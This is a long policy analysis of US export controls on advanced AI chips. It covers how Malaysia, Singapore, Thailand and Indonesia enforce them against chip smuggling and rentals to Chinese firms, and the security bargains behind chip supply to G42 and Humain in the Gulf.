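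Tenants may also try to stay below the threshold by dividing their rentals. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings. A tenant that rents 700 from each of ten unrelated landlords is harder to catch, because no landlord can see the other contracts. Training one large model across such sites is slow and difficult, but the tenant could use them to run experiments, generate training data or serve users. Summaries of the rule also differ on whose use counts towards the threshold. Wiley refers to computing power for a single entity, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If each tenant has its own allowance, one data centre could serve many Chinese companies without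 a licence.

Questions like these would normally come up in public comments before a rule took effect, but BIS issued this one without prior notice, using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Notice would have given Chinese companies more time to reserve chips, which some were already doing. But skipping the comment period means that any mistakes in the rule are now in force.

BIS may not be the best judge of what the text means, either. It said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension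 and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury has more experience of pressuring third countries because of its Russia sanctions. But BIS has to interpret the rule, process the licences and inspect the data centres. Hosts and suppliers may doubt how firmly it will enforce a policy that others wrote.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, had not passed the Senate when BIS issued its November rule. The bill would let BIS regulate chip rental without first finding an export or transfer. The November rule concerns overseas data centres and appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States, a gap the bill could close. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to withdraw than the AI Diffusion Rule was.

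ABC News described several other proposals in the Senate. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and another would have the Commerce Department track chips to detect diversion. A third would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. This proposal addresses the risk that allied suppliers will replace American ones, and would also make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to offer hubs an alternative to American chips.

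## Southeast Asian hosts: what they enforce and why

American agents cannot open a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport or search an office in Singapore without the local government's consent. The November rule therefore depends on local officials, who apply their own countries' laws. Malaysia matters most, because smugglers use it as a transit point and its southern state of Johor has become the fastest-growing data-centre hub in Southeast Asia.

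### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia had no specific control on AI chips until 14 July 2025. That day its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) described the requirement as a way to close gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to its permanent list of strategic goods.

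Malaysia's legal text is narrower than its announcement. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) relies on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on the permanent list. Exporters must notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The act defines this as activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such activity. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also ties the catch-all power to weapons proliferation. The definition does not obviously cover a Chinese company that wants chips to train a chatbot.

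MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* goes further than the directive itself. Under the guideline, anyone shipping a chip that meets the performance thresholds, which match the American ones of October 2023, should submit a form 30 days beforehand giving the end user, the final destination and whether the user is a military body. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. Honest exporters will probably file the form in every case, but a smuggler's lawyer could argue that the duty to notify never arose because nobody suspected a link to weapons. MITI evidently reads its powers more broadly, since the guideline lists penalties even for people who act without knowledge.

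An intentional breach can bring an individual 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million (about $2.4 million), or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million ($4.9 million). That is less than the recent grey-market price in China of two servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, so the prison term is the more serious threat.

A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. Malaysian officials therefore do not have to decide whether a particular Chinese buyer is acceptable, because they can check whether the United States has licensed the re-export. In effect, Malaysia enforces American export controls at its border through its own law.

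The permit rule applies only when someone tries to move the chips out of the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A customer in Shenzhen can rent a server in Johor without needing a permit. The brokering clause in the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* may also not apply to a trader in Kuala Lumpur who arranges a chip sale between two other countries, because it is headed "strategic items", a category that does not yet include AI chips.

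### Two seizures

Malaysian customs has announced two seizures since the permit began. On 5 June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), and on 15 October they found another 30 worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million). Both shipments were falsely described and were in transit through the airport's free trade zone.

The public record of both cases ends with the investigation. The Straits Times reported in June, and Fortune in October, that officers kept the servers and called in the Malaysian companies that had handled the shipments. Customs officials have not named a suspect or the final destination, and neither announcement mentioned charges. The officials did link both shipments to a syndicate they believe was behind five smuggling attempts.

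If that is right, the loss of 72 servers in June did not deter the syndicate, because smuggling can stay profitable despite seizures. For example, a smuggler who buys servers for $400,000 each and resells them at a 50 per cent markup earns $200,000 on each success and loses $400,000 on each seizure. The business makes money as long as customs catches fewer than one server in three.

The actual seizure rate is probably far lower. In 2024 and 2025, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia exceeded Malaysia's recorded exports to China by an average of $1.6 billion a year. The two seizures were worth about $25 million, or 1.6 per cent of that annual gap. Some of the gap may reflect legal trade, and the flow may have changed in 2026, but the seizure rate would have to be about 20 times higher for seizures alone to make smuggling unprofitable. Criminal charges could deter smugglers at a much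 lower rate.

### What Malaysia has at stake

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In 2021, data centres accounted for RM1.25 billion of approved investment, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That was 35.2 per cent of all approved investment.

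Much of Malaysia's data-centre industry is still planned. Its 117 approved projects, some running and others under construction, could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, about 17 times the 1,400 megawatts that Teoh gives as the industry's capacity. The United States therefore has more influence over Malaysia's future growth than over its existing data centres.

China matters to the industry too. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market, though some of that capacity runs social media and online shopping rather than AI training. Across all sectors, American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) describes the region's professed neutrality between the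 United States and China as part of its appeal to investors.

### How Malaysia reacted to the November rule

Malaysia's position changed within eight days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was not investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, because it had no credible evidence and no request from a foreign authority. Two days later he still saw no law he could apply to a company that bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). By 18 November, two days after BIS issued its rule, Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

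Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, which he said would give investors "clear direction". He also asked Washington to explain how the licences would work and how the rule applied to services for third parties. The government would notify all 117 projects once it had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and he wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. By then, MITI had begun checking with customs whether chips had left the country.

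Malaysia's government went further after BIS moved to put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List. It had the national investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. This notice covers more than an Entity List designation, which mainly restricts the supply of American goods, and it could affect actual Chinese use of chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL-owned data centre in Johor.

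Lenders had acted before either government. On 13 November, three days before BIS issued the rule, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. They expected delays of up to six months. One said that no lender would finance a company once Washington began to investigate it. YTL's power company, which owns its data centres, lost an eighth of its market value that week. Turkish banks had reacted in much the same way when they risked losing their dollar accounts, although in Malaysia the threat was to the borrower's chip supply.

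The executives spoke anonymously and the "half" is their impression, so it is only a rough guide. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry already faced doubts about financing and returns. Approved data-centre investment was RM95.8 billion in the first half of the year, an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter. If that figure and the nine-month total count the same projects, the third quarter added RM27.7 billion. Growth may therefore have been slowing before the Megaspeed scandal began.

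### Exports and tenants

Malaysia's permit and seizures concern chips that leave the country. To control the rental of chips that stay, officials would have to know who is using them, and they have almost no legal means of finding out. The government is considering a law that would require applicants to disclose a planned data centre's operator, its location and the number of AI chips it will bring in. An inspector could then count the chips and notice if any were missing, but the disclosures would not reveal that Alibaba was using them.

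Nvidia's contracts place more restrictions on its cloud partners than Malaysian law does. The company requires partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Under that limit, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the level at which BIS now requires a licence under the November rule.

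### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, as its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said repeatedly. Its own controls follow lists agreed among many countries. It does prosecute people who deceive suppliers, because that is fraud under Singapore law wherever the goods end up.

In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, worked for the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), the charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 people at Aperia told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. Investigators found that servers had gone on to Malaysia. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly posed as an employee of another buyer and told Super Micro that this buyer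 would keep the servers and lease them out.

The case has since grown to five people and six companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of one company and an executive of another, and that the two companies had together bought 917 servers from Aperia. That is nine times as many servers as Malaysian customs seized in 2026. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), and *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports an allegation that Wei used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to pay for a house.

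A fraud charge suits this trade because prosecutors have to prove only the false statement, not that a server reached China. But a buyer who tells the supplier the truth, or whom the supplier never asks, has not committed this kind of fraud. The case began with an anonymous tip to police, not a routine inspection.

Because Singapore is a billing centre, its financial investigators are more useful than its customs officers. Customers billed there accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use in the country, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the rest never entered Singapore, so even excellent port inspections would miss them. The contracts, invoices and bank accounts are in Singapore, where police can demand to see them.

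Those records were not enough in the Megaspeed case. Singapore's police and customs began investigating the company in February 2025 and found too little evidence to prosecute its former managing director, Alice Huang, over its server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. The prime minister said Singapore had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The two governments are now discussing a mechanism for American officials to do their own enforcement, and they have agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*).

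### Thailand and Indonesia

The most embarrassing allegation concerns a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that American authorities publicly flagged the company in May 2026, alleging that it had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The sum and region match those of the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case. A government may find it harder to investigate a company that helps carry out its policy than an unknown freight forwarder.

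Since 2019, Thailand has had a law on trade in goods connected with weapons of mass destruction. It can cover unlisted goods, but prosecutors would face the same difficulty as in Malaysia, because most Chinese buyers want the chips for commercial AI.

Indonesia has no comprehensive law on strategic goods and would have to rely mainly on customs and general trade law. Its best-known case is INF Tech's rental of 2,300 Blackwell chips, which involved no illegal shipment for customs to stop.

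| Country | Main legal tool | Public record | Power to check tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit for exports and transit | Two seizures, no announced charges | None in force; disclosure law under consideration |
| Singapore | Law against fraud | Five people and six companies charged | Helps American inspectors case by case |
| Thailand | Weapons-related trade law | US allegations against a Bangkok company | None known |
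| Indonesia | Customs and general trade law | Large rental by a Chinese start-up | None known |

Fulcrum argues that for many governments in the region, a lack of capacity is a bigger obstacle to enforcing controls than a lack of will. To identify a tenant's ultimate owner, an official may have to trace a chain of holding companies through Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and the chain can change after a merger. If Fulcrum is right, better ownership data and trained investigators will achieve more in Bangkok or Jakarta than heavier American threats.

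### Does policing pay?

Policing benefits a hub government only if it reduces the expected harm from an American penalty by more than the expense of policing and the harm from any retaliation combined. Whether Malaysia benefits depends on what its government polices.

Suppose Malaysia would lose $15 billion if the United States cut off its supply of AI chips. That is half of the data-centre investment Malaysia approved in nine months of 2026. Checking exports might cost $150 million a year, including inspectors and some lost trade. The checks would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of a cut-off by 1 percentage point ($0.15 billion ÷ $15 billion).

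Removing Chinese tenants would cost far more. If they occupy 700 megawatts and pay $1.5 million a megawatt, the lost rent is about $1 billion a year. Inspections would add $100 million, and a one-in-five chance of losing $9.3 billion of Chinese investment would add an expected loss of about $1.9 billion, bringing the total to about $3 billion. To justify that cost, removal would have to reduce the chance of a cut-off by 20 percentage points. The inputs are illustrative, but the difference in cost helps explain why Malaysia began with exports.

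It also helps explain why Johari told operators to follow the American rule rather than propose a Malaysian ban on Chinese tenants. Under that arrangement, a private landlord turns Alibaba away to protect its own chip supply. The government avoids most of the burden of enforcement, and Beijing has less reason to blame it.

Enforcement is an easier choice for Singapore than for Malaysia. Prosecuting fraud has little downside, needs no new law and protects Singapore's reputation with foreign companies that do business there. Few of the chips billed in Singapore enter the country, so it has less local business to lose.

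Washington may be weakening the incentive to enforce by giving little visible credit for it. Malaysia introduced its permit 16 months before the November rule, and Singapore had been prosecuting people for longer, but BIS put both under the same licence requirement as Indonesia. Both might have faced something worse had they done nothing, but their governments cannot see that benefit. On 1 December Johari warned that American tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Malaysia wants Washington to take into account its commitments under the two countries' trade agreement.

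Malaysians disagree about what those commitments are. Yin (2025) argued in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* that the agreement obliges the country to mirror American restrictions on "shared threats". MITI maintains in its published answers to questions about the agreement that Malaysia is not bound to follow US sanctions and will act under its own law, after discussion and a cost-benefit analysis. Parliament's role was also unsettled in July 2026, when Johari promised to consult MPs before any decision to ratify (*MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, The Star, 2026).

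### Cooperation or performance

Supporters of American pressure can point to changes in Malaysia and Singapore. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry did not regard AI servers as controlled goods, but four months later it began requiring permits for the chips inside them. Customs officers then seized 102 servers that might otherwise have left the country unnoticed. Malaysia has also told its data centres to drop seven blacklisted customers, and Singapore has let American inspectors into a company's premises.

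Sceptics of the hosts' enforcement can point to its timing and limited results. Malaysia announced its permit rule while Washington was preparing licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand. American lawmakers singled out Singapore in January 2025, a month before its police charged anyone, though Singapore's home affairs minister said the tip did not come from a foreign government. Malaysia's 2025 inquiry into a Chinese company's use of Nvidia servers found no illicit trade, and the two seizures were small compared with the suspected flow.

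Both sides agree that these governments respond to threats, so the dates do not settle the argument. The more important question is whether enforcement continues when attention moves elsewhere. Singapore has the stronger record on this, because its prosecutors were still adding defendants 21 months after the first charges. Malaysia's record would look stronger if it charged someone over the seized servers, or moved AI chips to its permanent list so that prosecutors no longer had to argue about weapons. Neither country has shown that it will police tenants without an American rule.

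### Turning to Chinese chips

If American supply comes with too many conditions, hosts could buy from Huawei instead. But in the best-documented decision so far, the Malaysian government distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI project. It did so in May 2025, after BIS issued new guidance on Chinese chips, as Seer and Tseng recount in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*.

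Beijing objects to third countries helping enforce American controls. That same month its Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the American guidance might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. In November 2025 the ministry told Malaysia that it had grave concerns about the trade agreement with Washington. After the November 2026 rule it threatened the United States with countermeasures, but China has not publicly punished Malaysia or Singapore for the seizures or prosecutions.

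A large switch to Huawei chips is unlikely while Chinese factories struggle to meet demand at home. Seer and Tseng note that many data centres in China are underused for lack of restricted chips, so they are an obvious first destination for any extra Ascends. Chinese tenants also went to Johor largely because they could use Nvidia hardware there. If both countries offered only Huawei chips, many would stay in China to avoid the trouble of moving data abroad.

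The risk will grow if Chinese factories begin to produce a surplus of AI chips. An owner in Johor with a power contract, an empty building and a willing Chinese tenant would then have good reason to install Huawei servers, and would depend less on chips that Washington could withhold. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built, and that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese customers.

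## Gulf hosts: chips in exchange for security commitments

Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects have many owners. In the Gulf, a few state-backed companies buy the chips, their sites are much larger, and their governments negotiate the supply directly with Washington. The main buyer in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and in Saudi Arabia it is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Governments can offer Washington things that a private data-centre landlord cannot, such as investment in the United States or a change in who owns the buyer. But a government that polices its own AI company also has a financial stake in it.

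### Chips approved and chips running

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about three and a half times the current capacity of Malaysia's whole data-centre industry. At full size the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE uses now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster intended for OpenAI.

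Approval for the chips came in steps. In October 2025 Washington cleared exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported. The next month it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 at about $1 billion, or $29,000 each, which suggests the department was counting single chips rather than the two-chip modules Nvidia also calls GB300s. On that reading, each company could buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much computing power as ByteDance rents in Malaysia. In July 2026 BIS let G42 buy chips without a licence or a numerical limit until April 2027.

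Few of these chips seem to be running at the campus. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that construction of the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, finished only in December 2026. The buildings were then just entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI had promised 200 megawatts in 2026, which now looks unlikely.

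Humain has made more visible progress on a smaller scale. By August 2026, AMD's MI355X chips in Saudi Arabia were serving customers there and abroad, according to a company announcement in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that installation would begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

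Humain's plans far exceed its chip supply. In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the number Washington approved that day. Its latest loans cover substations and power lines for up to 1,000 megawatts but chips for only about 25, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Qatar is behind the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, counts all three in a combined plan for 8 to 10 gigawatts, but neither the November 2025 approvals nor the July 2026 rule names a Qatari company.

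| Buyer | Approved | Running by early December 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no numerical limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | None confirmed at the new campus | 1 gigawatt for OpenAI, 5 gigawatts in all |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300s | AMD systems, number not public | 84 megawatts with Nvidia; a 500-megawatt site with xAI |
| Qatari companies | None named | None known | Part of the region's 8 to 10 gigawatts |

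The approvals set only a maximum, and there is no public count of the Nvidia chips that G42 or Humain has received. At Humain's ratio of about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold roughly 64,000 chips, nearly twice G42's first allowance.

### The terms of the bargain

The public terms are scattered across press releases and one BIS regulation, and some of the most important are known only from news reports.

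**Chinese equipment.** G42 made this concession first. Huawei had supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). G42 removed the existing equipment in 2024 in return for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The BIS regulation does not mention this term, so the evidence for it comes from the company and the press.

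The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), says that G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies. It says the computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments also promised to strengthen checks on customers. The announcement does not say who approves providers or whether they may rent the computing power to Chinese companies.

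G42 itself was due to receive about a fifth of the chips, but by July 2025 the Commerce Department no longer planned to approve that share, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The November approval reversed that decision. Reported totals vary widely. Fortune (2025) described talks about more than a million chips for the UAE, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* mentions reported agreements to let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 a year.

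**The approved list.** The most detailed official text is the BIS rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July 2026. It took the UAE out of D:4, one of the country groups that trigger the Gulf's licence requirement, but kept the requirement for AI chips going there. A shipment is exempt only if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list consists of:

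- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42; and
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The list controls who may hold the chips more clearly than who may rent them. BIS long held that selling computing power is not an export, so a customer who logs in from abroad may not count as an "end user". The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap because its licence requirement for large Chinese tenants applies in every country. The July rule also leaves other restrictions on uses and users in force for approved companies.

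The November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not describe. The Middle East Institute's January 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, raised the idea of making these requirements public. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres. There is no public information on what the monitoring records or whether it would reveal a tenant's real owner.

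**American ownership.** G42 and Core42 lose their exemption automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes this as an obligation to become American within nine months, but the rule also lets G42 apply again. The rule does not define a US company. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web.

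**Investment.** OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi cluster together with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. When the US Commerce Department approved the chips in November 2025, the Emirati ambassador linked the partnership to his country's spending on American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The often-quoted total of $1.4 trillion is a reported pledge. Neither the ambassador's statement nor the BIS rule makes chip deliveries depend on a schedule of payments.

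### Who checks, and what a breach would cost

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with Emirati authorities. It also promised to monitor whether G42 and Humain comply with the November 2025 conditions. American operators can see what happens in the parts of a site that they run. Outsiders can follow construction by satellite, as Epoch AI does, but cannot see who uses the chips.

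No published text sets a penalty for a particular breach, such as a missing rack or an undeclared tenant. BIS can revoke an export licence, refuse the next one or fine a company that breaks its conditions. These powers suit the 2025 approvals, which were licences. But the July rule removed the need for a licence, and G42's entry on the approved list contains no security or reporting conditions. The earlier conditions may continue through private agreements. The rule still requires every end user to be on the approved list, keeps BIS's general restrictions on uses and users, and adds an expiry date for G42 and Core42.

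That date gives Washington leverage, since G42 must seek permission again before most of its campus is built. Humain has even less freedom, because the July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia. The exemptions for the eight American companies and the Emirati government have no end date.

### The UAE's record on Russia

The United States has pressed the UAE over re-exports before, because Emirati traders sold restricted goods to Russia after 2022. The UAE's clearest response came in March 2023, when its central bank cancelled the licence of the Abu Dhabi branch of MTS Bank, a Russian lender that the United States and Britain had sanctioned. BIS now calls the UAE "a regional leader" in strategic trade controls, but it did so in a rule giving the UAE better treatment, and it cited no seizures, prosecutions or trade figures.

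Trade statistics cannot, without product-level figures from the UAE, settle whether re-exports to Russia fell. Other countries' figures show what they sent to Dubai, but Dubai supplies much of the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, so changes in its imports are weak evidence of how much is re-exported to Russia. Russian customs declarations would be a better source, but the main studies that use them stop at the end of 2023. Emirati regulators have acted when the financial system was at risk, but that record is not evidence that Emirati customs officers can stop a determined trader.

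The same secrecy would hamper a search for smuggled chips, because researchers could not check Taiwanese or Chinese records of servers against Emirati ones.

The Russian trade is a fair guide to how the UAE might handle small chip brokers in Dubai's free zones, but it is of little use for judging G42, which has far more to lose than an electronics trader and whose leaders are much closer to the government.

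### The case that Gulf hosts can enforce the controls

Gulf hosts have few alternatives to American chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia, and G42 has already given up its main Chinese supplier. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion and hold about 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, 25 times what G42's first approval allowed. Most of that computing power has yet to arrive, and the US government can block its delivery.

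Smuggling would be a bad bet for a company in this position. If G42 sold 1,000 B300s in China at the recent grey-market margin of about $190,000 each, it would make about $190 million. If discovery cost it $3.8 billion, a tenth of the value of the Stargate cluster, the sale would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were below 5 per cent. A thousand chips would also be hard to remove unnoticed from buildings that American companies help to run. The calculation is different for an employee who steals one rack, because the company bears most of the loss.

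Gulf hosts should also lose less business than Malaysia by refusing Chinese tenants, because about half of the Malaysian industry's capacity serves the Chinese market. A campus filled by American companies loses almost no business by turning Alibaba away. Humain's customers so far seem to fit this pattern. Besides the American company that is taking 50 megawatts, they include Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). But Nebius rents computing power to others, so Humain also has to know who Nebius's customers are.

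### The case against

The campuses are so large that even a small failure would be serious. Stargate UAE alone would have more computing power than Epoch AI's figures imply for all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. If 5 per cent of it reached Chinese users, they would gain the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, more than ByteDance is known to rent in Malaysia. Mattone reported that critics feared Beijing could rent G42's computing power. G42's break with Huawei makes this less likely, but the UAE still has close commercial ties with China, and a state can keep Chinese customers after it stops buying Chinese hardware.

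Outside scrutiny is weak. In Singapore, an anonymous tip led to public charges against people at a well-connected company. That seems unlikely to happen in Abu Dhabi, where G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. BIS's officer depends on the cooperation of a government that has strong reason to protect G42's reputation.

The United States will also lose some leverage as the campuses fill with chips. It can refuse to send chips, but once they are in Abu Dhabi they will keep working for years without its approval. If OpenAI trains models or serves customers there, a dispute that closed the site would hurt OpenAI too. The host would still need newer chips, which the United States could threaten to withhold, but that threat would be weaker than refusing to send the first ones.

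American interests may make even that threat hard to believe. A cut-off would reduce Nvidia's sales and could endanger the investment the UAE has promised. A private interest may also weaken the threat. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee found that Emirati officials and entities paid half a billion dollars for nearly half of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before the 2025 inauguration. The report lists at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including access to advanced chips. It is partisan, and the sequence does not prove that the investment caused the decisions. BIS gives military and commercial reasons that would apply without the investment. Even so, an Emirati official who knew of the investment might reasonably doubt that the administration would punish G42.

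American policy since 2025 supports both readings. Within nine months, Washington went from approving only American buyers to giving G42 a quota, and then to lifting it. But it has never given G42 permanent access, and The Next Web noted that each concession had earned a permission that expires. April 2027 will be the first real test. If BIS renews the exemption without a change of ownership or any public account of G42's compliance, later deadlines will matter little.

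### Data centres in a war zone

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover the data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Guard also published satellite footage of the Stargate campus and named it as a potential target (The Next Web).

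Insurance against such attacks became scarce and expensive. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said that the price of a $100 million policy against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 a year to $5 million (Hoffman 2026, *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). The maximum cover a developer could buy for one site fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the projected cost of Stargate UAE. These figures date from early April, during the crisis, and prices may have fallen since. Even the old limit would have covered only 8 per cent of the cluster's cost, so its owners would have carried most of the war risk anyway.

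State-backed owners can do that more easily than private ones. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its investment in the Middle East after an Iranian attack damaged one of its sites, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. G42, by contrast, said its conviction had "only deepened". Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* cited an expected 15 to 20 per cent rise in the capital cost of new Gulf data centres, to cover stronger buildings, anti-drone systems and spare power. The Middle East Institute argued that the attacks had not frightened investors away. In Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), investors and analysts expected the UAE to stay active but perhaps to build more of its capacity abroad.

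The American government remained willing to send chips despite the war. BIS widened the UAE's access four months after the strikes and gave the country's help against Iran as one of its reasons. That help may also make BIS slower to punish a breach, because Washington would be penalising a wartime partner.

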